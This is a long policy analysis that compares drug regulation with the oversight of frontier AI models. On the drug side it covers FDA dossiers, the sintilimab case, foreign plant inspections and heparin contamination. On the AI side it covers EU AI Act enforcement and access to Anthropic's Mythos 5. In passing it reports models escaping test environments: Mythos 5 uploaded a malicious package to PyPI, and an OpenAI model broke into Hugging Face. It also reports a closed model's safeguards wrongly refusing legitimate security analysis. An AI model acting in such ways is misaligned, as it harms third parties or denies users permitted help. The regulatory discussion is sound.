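The department withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them American, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic promised to tell the government about any malicious activity, to find and address security risks, and to help write standards for later models (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's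 Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the result a licensing system in disguise and argues that it may be worse than the FDA's. Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval too, but points out that the FDA must base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks. With the June order, no one outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous or what had made them safe again.

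### From July to September

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as having lost its access in June, and CEPS lists ENISA among the organisations that already had the model. But the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). The order therefore blocked an offer ENISA had not yet been able to take up.

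The order was in force for only 18 of the roughly 100 days between Anthropic's offer and ENISA's first confirmed tests. For the rest of that time, the reported dispute was over how much ENISA could do with the model (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI*, 2026). Washington may also have slowed these talks. After the order ended, only approved American organisations had access to Mythos 5 at first, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on extending access to international partners. Neither side has published the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay Anthropic, Brussels or Washington caused.

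On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for the access (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released only a week earlier.

The day before, Anthropic had published a review of cases in which four of its models reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. So the demand for secure arrangements on the European side was reasonable, even if it prolonged the wait.

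### Which Mythos?

ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to approved partners on 1 September (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing.

The omission matters because, as in the tests of other American models, a refusal could come from the model or from a filter around it. Just as a drug laboratory records the batch number of the tablets it tests, an evaluator should at least name the model version and say which safeguards were on. That customers get the same system is harder to prove, and that work can come later.

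In June, whether an organisation kept access also depended on which version it used. Some early members of Project Glasswing could still use Mythos Preview while the newer models were switched off (The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). An organisation with "access to Mythos" therefore did not necessarily have a working model.

Even the British institute's access was not secure. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, though comparable American bodies got the model, according to a Financial Times report that The Next Web summarises. This was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, and Anthropic gave no public reason. It may have been an isolated decision, since the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release the same month. But the institute was no less capable in September than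 in April, so capacity alone can't explain who gets access.

### The powers that began on 2 August

While ENISA was waiting, the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Four articles matter most:

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the developer's technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether it complies |
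| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to it, including source code |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Published accounts sometimes misstate the legal basis for examining models and the fines for refusing access. The Next Web attributes the power to examine models to Article 55, which lists developers' duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for refusing access at 1% of turnover, but Article 101 applies the 3% maximum to refusals too, as CMS says. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

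The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists what the Commission can demand under Article 92, including the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. On paper this is white-box access, covering everything the developer's own staff can reach and more. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which would deal with part of the confidentiality problem in ENISA's talks.

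ENISA got Mythos 5 from Anthropic by agreement and for defensive use, and the Commission announced no decision under Article 92. ENISA's tests therefore do not show these powers being used, although The Next Web presents the tests as one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was meant to create. The prospect of an Article 92 decision may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

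The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if those fail. Its first formal step was to request information, and by late August the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), those requests concerned copyright, and a smaller group of leading developers got separate questions about security. The Commission asked this group how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. The answers could show whether other evaluators face the same limits as ENISA, but the Commission has not named the recipients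 or published their answers.

### Does the Act reach a model that is not on sale in Europe?

The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world who place a general-purpose model on the EU market. It does not cover research, testing and development before that point. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, said in April that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market.

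Drug law has a similar gap, which does little harm because a medicine that nobody sells in Europe seldom hurts Europeans. But an attacker anywhere in the world can use a hacking model against a European hospital.

The Act also covers cases where an AI system's output is used in the EU. CMS considers whether the Act could therefore apply to a model blocked in Europe if someone used it to attack European computers, and finds the answer unclear. The argument that it could apply looks weak, because the rule on output is about AI systems, the finished products built on models, while the duties on systemic risk fall on developers of the models themselves.

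Commission guidelines also treat a developer that uses a model only internally as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. This might cover a model that a company uses to run a European service, but it would be harder to apply to one it shares with a few American partners for security work.

The Commission has a better argument for access to Mythos 5. Anthropic has offered Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more restrictions, worldwide since 1 July. If the underlying model is what matters, Mythos 5 is already on the European market under another name, and the Commission could demand access to it without Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could reply that the restricted version is a separate product, and the Commission has not publicly tested the point. The argument would not have worked in April, when Mythos Preview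 had no public counterpart.

The Act does give the Commission some warning before release, because developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. In urgent cases the Commission can also take interim measures to keep a model off the market, but only with initial evidence that the developer has broken the rules. A new model can therefore go on sale unless the Commission finds grounds to stop it, whereas a new drug stays off the market until the regulator has seen enough evidence to approve it. Such grounds are hard to find without first testing the model.

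### Representatives on the regulator's territory

Regulators can deal with a distant company by making it appoint a local representative. The FDA requires foreign drug factories to name an agent in the United States, and Article 54 of the AI Act similarly requires foreign developers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the office why. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the models pose a systemic risk.

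South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies with no office in the country to appoint a domestic agent, who submits the results of their safety measures to the government. The penalty for not appointing one is at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. That is too small to matter much to a frontier developer, so compliance depends mostly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the South Korean government.

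A representative gives the regulator a contact and a set of documents much like a drug company's dossier. But the representative doesn't hold the weights of a closed model, and can't give an evaluator access to it if the developer refuses or the developer's government forbids it.

### Could the EU have overcome the American order?

If the Commission's powers had begun in June, Anthropic could have faced a European fine for withholding Mythos 5 and American penalties for providing it. It would almost certainly have obeyed the US government, because it is based in the United States and breaking US export-control law can be a crime.

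Threatening to block sales would not have helped either. The American order had already taken both models off the European market, so a European ban would have cost Anthropic nothing more. The Commission could have acted against the company's other models, but that would have punished a developer that had already agreed to give access.

Drug regulators can deal more easily with an obstructive home state. If a government keeps inspectors out of a factory, the importing country can refuse the factory's medicines, and the home state loses exports it presumably wanted. Refusing imports would have put less pressure on the US government in June 2026, because it had itself chosen to give up the exports.

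### Staff and plans

Even without such a conflict, the AI Office would find it hard to use its powers often. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández). Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The office can bring in outside experts, including members of its scientific panel of 60. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it may count against the people who know closed models best, since most of them learned about those models by working with the developers.

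In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a week after the American order ended, the Commission complains that access to the strongest cyber models depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions". It plans to support a European model-evaluation centre in 2027. It also wants a secure platform by the end of 2026 where agencies and companies can try out models for defence, but they would have to arrange their own access to them.

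The plan also promises guidance by the end of 2026 on how developers should grant access to European organisations. The guidance will include steps for the EU to take if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access, but it will impose no new obligations on developers. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped ENISA in June, because the company could not lawfully have fulfilled it without a licence from the US government.

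## Reviewing a dossier of evidence gathered abroad

An evaluator who can't test a closed model can still ask the developer for evidence. Drug regulators usually do this, even when the trials took place outside their jurisdiction.

### How a drug application is built and read

A company that wants to sell a medicine in several countries can send much the same file to each regulator. Regulators and drug companies agreed on the file's structure, the Common Technical Document, through a body called the International Council for Harmonisation. RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations* lists China, the EU, Japan and the United States among the places that accepted the electronic version in early 2025. The FDA's *M4 Organization of the Common Technical Document* (2017) sets out its five modules:

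- **Module 1** holds the forms and the proposed label, which differ from region to region.
- **Module 2** summarises the rest of the file.
- **Module 3** covers quality, meaning what the drug contains and how the firm makes it.
- **Module 4** contains the reports of laboratory and animal studies.
- **Module 5** contains the reports of studies in people.

The format doesn't determine which studies a company must do, so a company can send the FDA a well-organised file about a trial that the FDA would have advised against.

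Reviewers start with the summaries and then read the study reports. In the United States they can go further, because companies also submit datasets with a record for each patient. The FDA's statisticians can recalculate the main result, try other ways of handling patients who dropped out, and look for hospitals whose figures seem odd.

European reviewers have usually had less detailed data. Companies mostly send the European Medicines Agency (EMA) aggregated data that it can't break down again, according to *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*. One of the world's leading drug regulators has therefore relied mostly on applicants' own calculations. In September 2022, the agency began a pilot with patient-level data (EMA, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*). It has since extended the pilot and planned a further report for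 late 2026 (EMA, *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot*, 2025).

### The American rule on foreign data

The FDA can approve a drug on foreign trials alone. The rule is section 314.106 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Foreign data* (2006), and the copy on FindLaw shows the same conditions in force in January 2025:

- The data apply to American patients and American medical practice.
- Investigators of recognised competence ran the studies.
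- The FDA can treat the data as valid, after an inspection or other checks if it needs them.

An application that fails any of these can't be approved on the foreign data alone. The FDA may apply the rule flexibly, though, and its reviewers say this could be justified when patients have no good treatment, the disease is rare, or the drug belongs to a new class.

### Sintilimab

Innovent, a company in Suzhou, developed the cancer drug sintilimab with the American firm Eli Lilly. The drug blocks PD-1, a protein that restrains T cells, so that these immune cells can attack tumours. The companies asked the FDA to approve it for advanced lung cancer based on one trial, ORIENT-11, which enrolled 397 patients at 48 centres, all in China.

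The trial succeeded by the measure it used. *FDA Opening Remarks* (Singh, 2022) reports that patients given sintilimab with chemotherapy went a median of 8.9 months before their cancer worsened or they died, compared with 5.0 months for patients given chemotherapy and a placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.48, so sintilimab roughly halved the risk of worsening or death at any given time. The 95% confidence interval was 0.36 to 0.64, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

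Harpreet Singh, who directed the FDA division responsible, objected mainly that ORIENT-11 had compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone. Three days before the first patient joined, the FDA had given full approval to a rival PD-1 drug, pembrolizumab, for use with chemotherapy. In pembrolizumab's own trial, median survival was 22 months with the drug and 10.6 months without it. American doctors would not have put patients on chemotherapy alone after that, so the companies couldn't have run ORIENT-11 in the United States. The trial also couldn't show whether sintilimab was as good as the treatment Americans already had.

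ORIENT-11 also fell short of American standards because its main outcome was time until the cancer worsened, whereas the FDA wanted proof that patients lived longer. Lilly did have survival figures that looked good, and its statistician showed that after about 160 deaths the p-value stayed below a conservative threshold.

The FDA's statistician had already told the committee that nobody could set a valid threshold after the fact. A company that keeps checking its results has several chances to find a fluke: five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level produce a false positive about 14% of the time. Trials therefore use a stricter threshold for each early check, which depends on the information fraction:

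information fraction = deaths so far / deaths planned for the final analysis.

ORIENT-11's original plan gave no final number of deaths, so the fraction had no denominator. The FDA could see this because it had the trial's plan as well as its results.

The argument about patients was weaker. The patients in ORIENT-11 were all Chinese, their median age was 61, and 76% were men. Americans with the disease have a median age of about 70, and about half are men. But pembrolizumab's trial wasn't representative of America either, as 94% of its patients were white and 2.3% were black. Jorge Nieva, a member of the FDA's advisory committee, said that most trials enrol unusually young and healthy patients, and that doctors knew this class of drug well enough to expect similar results. Nieva added that the approved drugs had also been compared with chemotherapy. Pembrolizumab had been, but there was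 no better treatment to compare it with when its trial began.

The transcript the FDA (2022) published shows that the rule leaves much to the agency's judgement on competence and validity. Singh called recognised competence "somewhat subjective". The FDA had previously inspected 10 of the 48 sites for other trials, while Innovent said at least half had taken part in trials that led to FDA approvals. For ORIENT-11 itself, inspectors visited two sites, both of which had under-reported side effects and other medicines patients were taking. The inspectors found no fraud and didn't think the omissions changed the result, but Singh still called it "questionable" whether the FDA would consider the data validated.

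The advisory committee met on 10 February 2022 and voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run further trials before the FDA decided. It did not vote on approval. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), members generally expected sintilimab to work much the same way in Americans, but most wanted proof that it did.

The FDA refused the application the following month. Eli Lilly's *Lilly Announces Complete Response Letter for Sintilimab* (2022) says the agency recommended a trial in several regions to show that patients on sintilimab lived about as long as those on standard treatment. One committee member had warned that such a trial might take nearly a decade.

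### Had the FDA invited the application?

In April 2019 Richard Pazdur, head of the FDA's cancer centre, urged Chinese companies to bring PD-1 drugs to America and undercut Western prices. More competition "could potentially be a great thing for everyone", he said (BioCentury's *FDA's Pazdur encourages Chinese companies to bring low-cost PD-1 drugs*, 2019). Innovent said it had relied on these comments when it applied with only Chinese data (Pink Sheet's *Casualty Of Change?*).

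Pazdur answered that remarks at a conference were not regulatory policy. He also said that circumstances had changed, because the FDA had since approved at least seven more lung cancer treatments based on survival data and patients were demanding more diverse trials. BioCentury's *Pazdur steers ODAC away from PD-1s tested only in China* reports that a Lilly executive conceded the FDA's position might have shifted, or "maybe we misinterpreted it".

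Pazdur's comments may explain why the companies applied, but not why they ran the trial as they did, since ORIENT-11 enrolled its first patient in August 2018, more than seven months before he spoke. Innovent designed the trial for approval in China and first discussed it with the FDA in April 2020, when the results were in. Pazdur's appeal to price was odd, since the FDA wrote in its own slides for the meeting that it doesn't consider price in its decisions.

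The FDA knew of at least 25 cancer drug programmes run only in China, so it was also setting a precedent. In 2023, however, it approved toripalimab, another Chinese PD-1 drug, for a rare cancer of the upper throat, based on trials conducted in Asia.

### The three conditions applied to a model

Applicability is partly easier to establish for models than for drugs. Models have no equivalent of patients' differences in age or body weight, and a model run with the same parameters and settings behaves alike in China and the United States. But a developer's tests may still not cover what a foreign evaluator needs to know. Tests in English alone, for example, would have missed most of the censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking. A developer could also repeat the mistake made in ORIENT-11 by showing only that its safeguards stop last year's jailbreaks.

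Competence is harder to establish. Doctors trained in good clinical practice ran ORIENT-11 at dozens of hospitals, and ethics boards oversaw them. A developer's own staff run most of the tests in a model dossier, and no comparable qualification exists for them. An evaluator can check the developer's record, above all whether others who repeated its earlier tests got similar results.

Validation is where AI has a real advantage. The FDA could not repeat a trial on 397 cancer patients, so it visited two sites and had to guess about the other 46. An evaluator with access to the model can often repeat a test in days and add tasks that the developer has never seen. To do so, a reviewer would need:

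- the exact version of the model, and a list of the filters that were on
- the instructions, sampling settings and tools the model had, and its limits on time and tokens
- the tasks and the scoring program, including any model that graded the answers
- the number of attempts at each task, and the rule for choosing which counted
- full transcripts, including failed and discarded runs
- details of any fine-tuning that the testers used to bring out hidden abilities.

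Small omissions can change the result, as CAISI found when it left out one of Z.ai's prompts.

An evaluator without access to the model can check the file only by inspecting the developer's records. Inspection also matters when the developer may have falsified the file, since invented transcripts can look as orderly as real ones.

### Model Reports and system cards

The Model Report in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest AI equivalent to a drug dossier. Developers that sign the code agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, normally by the time they release it in Europe. The report describes the model, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and gives the methods, scoring and results of its safety evaluations. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

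System cards are documents that developers publish when they release a model. They often contain many pages on dangerous abilities, refusals and deceptive behaviour, but each company decides what to include.

| What a reviewer needs | Drug application to the FDA | EU Model Report | Typical system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan fixed before testing | Trial protocol and statistical plan | Risk thresholds in the developer's safety framework, but no plan for each test | Seldom |
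| Individual results | A record for each patient | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | Mostly averages, with chosen examples |
| Who did the testing | Named investigators and sites | The access and resources that internal and outside testers had | Often the names of outside testers |
| A way to check | Inspection and reanalysis | Further requests; the AI Office can separately demand access to the model | Repeat tests, if the weights are public |

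A reviewer can see from five samples what a test looked like, but needs more to check its score. If the developer had graded 20% of the answers incorrectly, five random samples would include none of the errors about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The AI Office has the right to ask for more samples, and routinely doing so would be worthwhile.

The missing test plan is a bigger weakness. A developer can try several prompts or several versions of a benchmark and report only the one that gives the result it wants. The reviewer then has the same problem that the FDA's statistician had with ORIENT-11's survival figures, but without a test plan that would reveal it. Asking developers to register their main safety tests before they run them would take little effort.

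Nor is the Model Report a request for permission, since the developer can release the model without the AI Office's approval.

### China's filing system

China requires something close to approval. Any developer, Chinese or foreign, that wants to offer a model to the Chinese public must submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets China's content rules (Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026)). Chinese regulators call this a filing, but a developer can't lawfully launch a public chatbot without one.

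China's system sets a pass mark, which American and European reviews mostly lack. Under a technical standard that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions, and may refuse at most 5% of a list of questions it should answer.

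Pass marks are feasible here because the regulator mainly wants to know how the model answers, and black-box tests can show that. These tests reveal much less about what a model can do, so a model could pass by giving acceptable answers and still be able to break into a company's network.

The filing requirement depends on market access, like the FDA's power over foreign factories. It covers services for the public in China, so a developer with no Chinese customers can ignore it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, and there is little evidence of how the system would treat a foreign frontier model.

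### The debate about an "FDA for AI"

Western proposals for approval date from at least 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked Congress for an "FDA-like" regime to weigh a model's risks and benefits before large-scale release. That year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, which expressly excluded international questions. In 2024 the AI Now Institute in New York stressed a less obvious benefit of the FDA's power, which is that it makes companies produce information nobody would otherwise have.

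*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The veto and the prospect of needing approval for their next product both give firms a reason to test carefully.

They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that AI may not meet. A drug regulator can identify the product, which is a molecule, and knows many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage. With a frontier model, it is hard to identify the product or to estimate the probability of harms that nobody has yet seen. The harms may also spread from one system to another, and many companies may help build and deploy a model.

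Two years later, defining the product looks as hard as ever. A regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether Mythos 5 and Fable 5 need one approval or two. The argument about unknown harms is now somewhat weaker for cyberattacks, because evaluators can measure how far a model gets in a simulated network, but it remains strong for loss of human control.

Carpenter and Ezell also assume that the regulator can see when a firm is testing and follows its trials on roughly the same schedule. This fairly describes trials in the United States, but the FDA didn't know ORIENT-11 existed until its main results were in. So with foreign developers, the FDA itself does not always meet the conditions for an FDA for AI.

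### Making market access depend on testing

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, and in July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Both rely on independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that the government would license and developers would pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

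In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that neither proposal requires anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. They are not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. Sexton wants a compulsory review before release, by either the American testing centre or private auditors, and a budget of at least $100 million a year for the centre. The memo says the aim isn't to give the government a standing veto, but it also says a model that fails the review should stay off the market, which would give the government a veto if the centre does the reviewing.

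The proposal in Just Security would require all capable models, including Chinese open-weight ones, to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the American market. If later tests revealed a flaw, the regulator could withdraw the model. Applying the same tests to everyone would make it harder to pass off protectionism as safety, especially if the regulator published the results.

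Such a rule would work best on companies that sell access to a model. Moonshot might submit to testing for access to American customers, and an American cloud company would probably stop offering a model that failed. But withdrawing a model wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded, and a developer that gives its weights away has less to lose from a ban than a drug company.

The usual objection to requiring approval is that it delays useful products. Sexton concedes that developers release models every few months while agencies like the FDA can take years. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. Nieva had made a similar point about sintilimab, warning that excluding trials like ORIENT-11 would leave patients with fewer drugs and higher prices.

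For AI, the delay could also weaken security. Just Security describes how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during testing in 2026. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with an American closed model, but the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. The company then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. If GLM-5.2 had not yet been approved in America, a law-abiding company like Hugging Face might have had to do without it, while attackers could still have downloaded it.

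## Inspecting drug plants in India and China

A reviewer can find gaps in a dossier, but somebody has to visit the factory to check whether the records behind it are real. The FDA sends its own investigators abroad to do this, most often to India and China. Evaluators could in principle visit foreign AI developers in the same way.

### From the list of plants to the border

A complaint or an application for a new drug may prompt the FDA to inspect a factory near Hyderabad that makes tablets for American pharmacies. Most inspections, though, are routine surveillance, for which the FDA ranks plants using a risk model based on each plant's record, the harm a defective product could do, and the time since the last inspection.

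According to GAO (2022), the FDA had about 4,200 American and foreign plants in its catalogue for fiscal year 2020 and enough staff for 1,500 surveillance inspections. It set aside 450 of these inspections for plants it had never inspected or had not inspected for five years. The other 1,050 went to the plants with the highest risk scores.

The catalogue is a weak point because firms register themselves. Some register even though they don't sell to Americans, because registration can look like an endorsement. About 40% of the plants assigned to the FDA's China office in 2017 and 2018 turned out not to need inspection. Staff there began calling newly registered plants, and by 2019 the share was below 10%. These calls don't reach plants that never registered, and FDA officials believe that many such plants supply America through other countries.

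Once the Hyderabad plant is on the list, it usually learns of the inspection well in advance. GAO told Congress in 2019 that investigators travelling from the United States generally gave about 12 weeks' notice, while American plants almost never got any. The FDA's India office gave three to five days' notice, or sometimes half an hour, but its staff took part in only a tenth of inspections in India. The FDA gave notice to avoid wasted trips, get help with travel and keep its investigators safe. Of 18 investigators GAO interviewed, 14 saw drawbacks, mainly that a plant could clean up or write new procedures before they arrived. Some said they could still catch serious problems because electronic records show when every change and deletion happened.

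The investigator typically works alone on a three-week trip that may cover three countries, so staying longer at one plant leaves less time for the next. The inspected firm supplies the translator, who may be an employee or a paid consultant. One investigator arrived at a Chinese plant that had promised English speakers, found none, and conducted the interviews with a translation app on a phone. Investigators can see some problems without a translator. At an Indian plant, an investigator pointed out a live moth floating in raw material, and the staff went on making the drug with it.

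At the end of the visit, the investigator gives the managers a Form 483, which lists the objectionable conditions. The firm replies in writing, explaining what it has done about them. The investigator also writes a full report and recommends one of three classifications: no action, voluntary action by the firm, or official action by the FDA. Between 2012 and 2018, investigators found deficiencies in 64% of foreign inspections and 59% of domestic ones. Only 8% of the foreign inspections ended in official action, the most serious classification.

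The FDA may send a plant in that class a letter warning that it may refuse the plant's drugs at the border and withhold approval of new drugs whose applications list the plant. It can also issue an import alert, which lets border staff detain the plant's shipments without examining them. The FDA then doesn't have to prove that any particular shipment is defective.

### Why firms rarely refuse

A drug firm in Hyderabad may legally turn away an FDA investigator. But under the 2012 law on obstructed inspections, its drugs would then count as adulterated, even if nothing were wrong with them, and the FDA could stop them at the border. A firm that wants to sell in the United States therefore has little choice but to allow the inspection.

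The rule also removes an incentive to refuse inspections. Without it, a firm with something to hide might do better to keep inspectors out, because the FDA would then have no findings to act on.

### How often inspectors come

Based on figures in GAO's 2024 report, about 58% of the drug plants subject to FDA inspection were abroad.

| Location | Plants subject to inspection, January 2024 | Inspections, fiscal 2019 | Inspections, fiscal 2023 | 2023 inspections per 100 plants |
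|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 592 | 305 | 212 | 36 |
| China | 487 | 167 | 90 | 18 |
| All foreign countries | 2,763 | 977 | 621 | 22 |
| United States | 1,980 | 694 | 444 | 22 |

The FDA therefore reached at most 22% of foreign plants in 2023, and fewer if it visited some of them twice. At that pace, a plant could expect an inspection every four or five years. The FDA inspected American plants at the same rate, so the foreign programme's main weakness is now the quality of its inspections rather than their number. Long notice, a fixed departure date and reliance on the firm's own translator limit what an investigator can learn.

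The pandemic showed how easily such a programme can stop. The FDA carried out three foreign inspections from March to 1 October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. The number of plants that had gone five years without an inspection grew. These plants and those with no inspection history accounted for more than 80% of the surveillance inspections planned for fiscal 2022, which left little time for the plants that the risk model ranked highest. Inspections were still below their 2019 level in 2023, partly because the FDA lacked staff. In June 2024, four of the seven investigator posts in the FDA's India office were vacant, as were seven of the nine in China, where recruits worried about national security laws.

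In March 2022 the FDA began a pilot programme to find out whether unannounced inspections work better than announced ones. It planned about 250 unannounced inspections and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice, across India and China. Inspections with up to 72 hours' notice counted as unannounced. The FDA sent investigators in pairs for safety, which raised the cost. On one early visit, investigators found that the plant had gone out of business. By May 2024 the FDA had started 94 unannounced inspections in India and 16 in China.

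In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would use unannounced inspections more widely abroad, although GAO had reported that the final evaluation was several years away. The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, said that foreign companies had enjoyed "a double standard". The agency also planned to clarify that investigators may refuse hotels and transport arranged by the firms. It said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms received advance notice. This suggests that foreign plants need close attention, but only a comparison like the pilot's can show how much more inspectors find when they arrive unannounced.

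The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for fiscal 2025 counts 218 inspections in China and 217 in India. These figures cover both drug and medical-device plants and leave out most visits tied to new applications, so they can't show whether drug inspections have recovered. The same report lists 4,816 registered foreign drug establishments, far more than GAO's 2,763, partly because it includes makers of animal drugs and other products that GAO left out.

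### Heparin

Heparin stops blood from clotting, and hospitals use it in dialysis and heart surgery. Manufacturers make it from pig intestines, and more than half of the world's supply starts in China. Small workshops extract crude heparin, traders called consolidators mix the output of many workshops, and a factory purifies the mixture into the active ingredient.

In 2004 the American company Baxter asked the FDA for permission to buy its ingredient from a new factory, Changzhou SPL. The Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008), prepared for a hearing in the US House of Representatives, describes how a mix-up led the FDA to skip an inspection. An FDA employee requesting the inspection picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a computer menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". He entered the right identification numbers, but the software didn't flag that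 they belonged to a different plant. The FDA had inspected Changzhou Pharmaceutical in 2002 for two much simpler drugs, so the official in charge decided no visit was necessary.

The mix-up was only part of the explanation. The FDA's criteria for inspections before approval did not include how hard a drug was to make or where the plant was. Baxter knew that the FDA had never inspected Changzhou SPL. *Baxter Heparin Manufacturing Process*, a set of slides from the hearing, put the average gap between FDA inspections at 2.7 years for American plants and over 30 years for Chinese ones.

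In January 2008 the FDA began to receive reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. Baxter recalled nine lots of heparin on 17 January and soon wanted to recall nearly all its heparin. Because Baxter supplied about half the American market, the FDA had it wait until 29 February, when a competitor could make up the shortage (GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010)).

On 17 March the FDA identified the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered version of a cheap dietary supplement. It cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin, so somebody had probably added it for profit. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the standard test measured how well a sample prevented clotting, on the assumption that impure heparin would be weaker. The contaminant also prevents clotting, so the adulterated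 drug passed.

FDA investigators finally visited Changzhou SPL in February 2008. They found that the factory could not show that its process removed impurities, and that it did not check its suppliers properly. A warning letter on 21 April blocked its exports to the United States. Baxter's auditors had visited five months before the FDA and formed a much better opinion of the plant, even though Baxter had a strong commercial reason to want safe heparin.

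An inspection in 2004 could not have found an ingredient added years later. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* concludes that the adulteration happened in the first steps of production, before the heparin reached a factory like Changzhou SPL. But investigators might have noticed the poor supplier checks and made the plant improve them.

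The FDA never found the source. Two Chinese consolidators refused full inspections, and one of them would not let investigators walk through its laboratory or see its records. The FDA classified both visits as "no action indicated" because officials believed that a refusal alone did not usually allow them to detain a firm's products. The 2012 law made refusal a sufficient reason for detention. It would not have stopped Chinese regulators from sealing some firms' stocks, which left at least one firm unable to work out which of its suppliers were responsible.

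The number of deaths is uncertain. The subcommittee's staff gave a figure of at least 81, and *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* repeats it, attributing those deaths to the contaminant. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* gives a figure of more than 100 in North America. According to GAO, the FDA examined 94 reports of deaths and judged that heparin was a probable or likely cause of three, but it could not tell whether even those patients had received contaminated heparin. Only 13 of the reports gave a lot number, and many of the patients had already been very ill.

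Three deaths is still probably too low a count. Reported deaths among heparin patients averaged 11 a month from February to October 2007 and reached 54 in February 2008. Some of the increase may come from duplicate reports and from doctors reporting deaths they would otherwise have attributed to illness. But a fivefold rise is hard to explain unless the contaminant caused some of the deaths.
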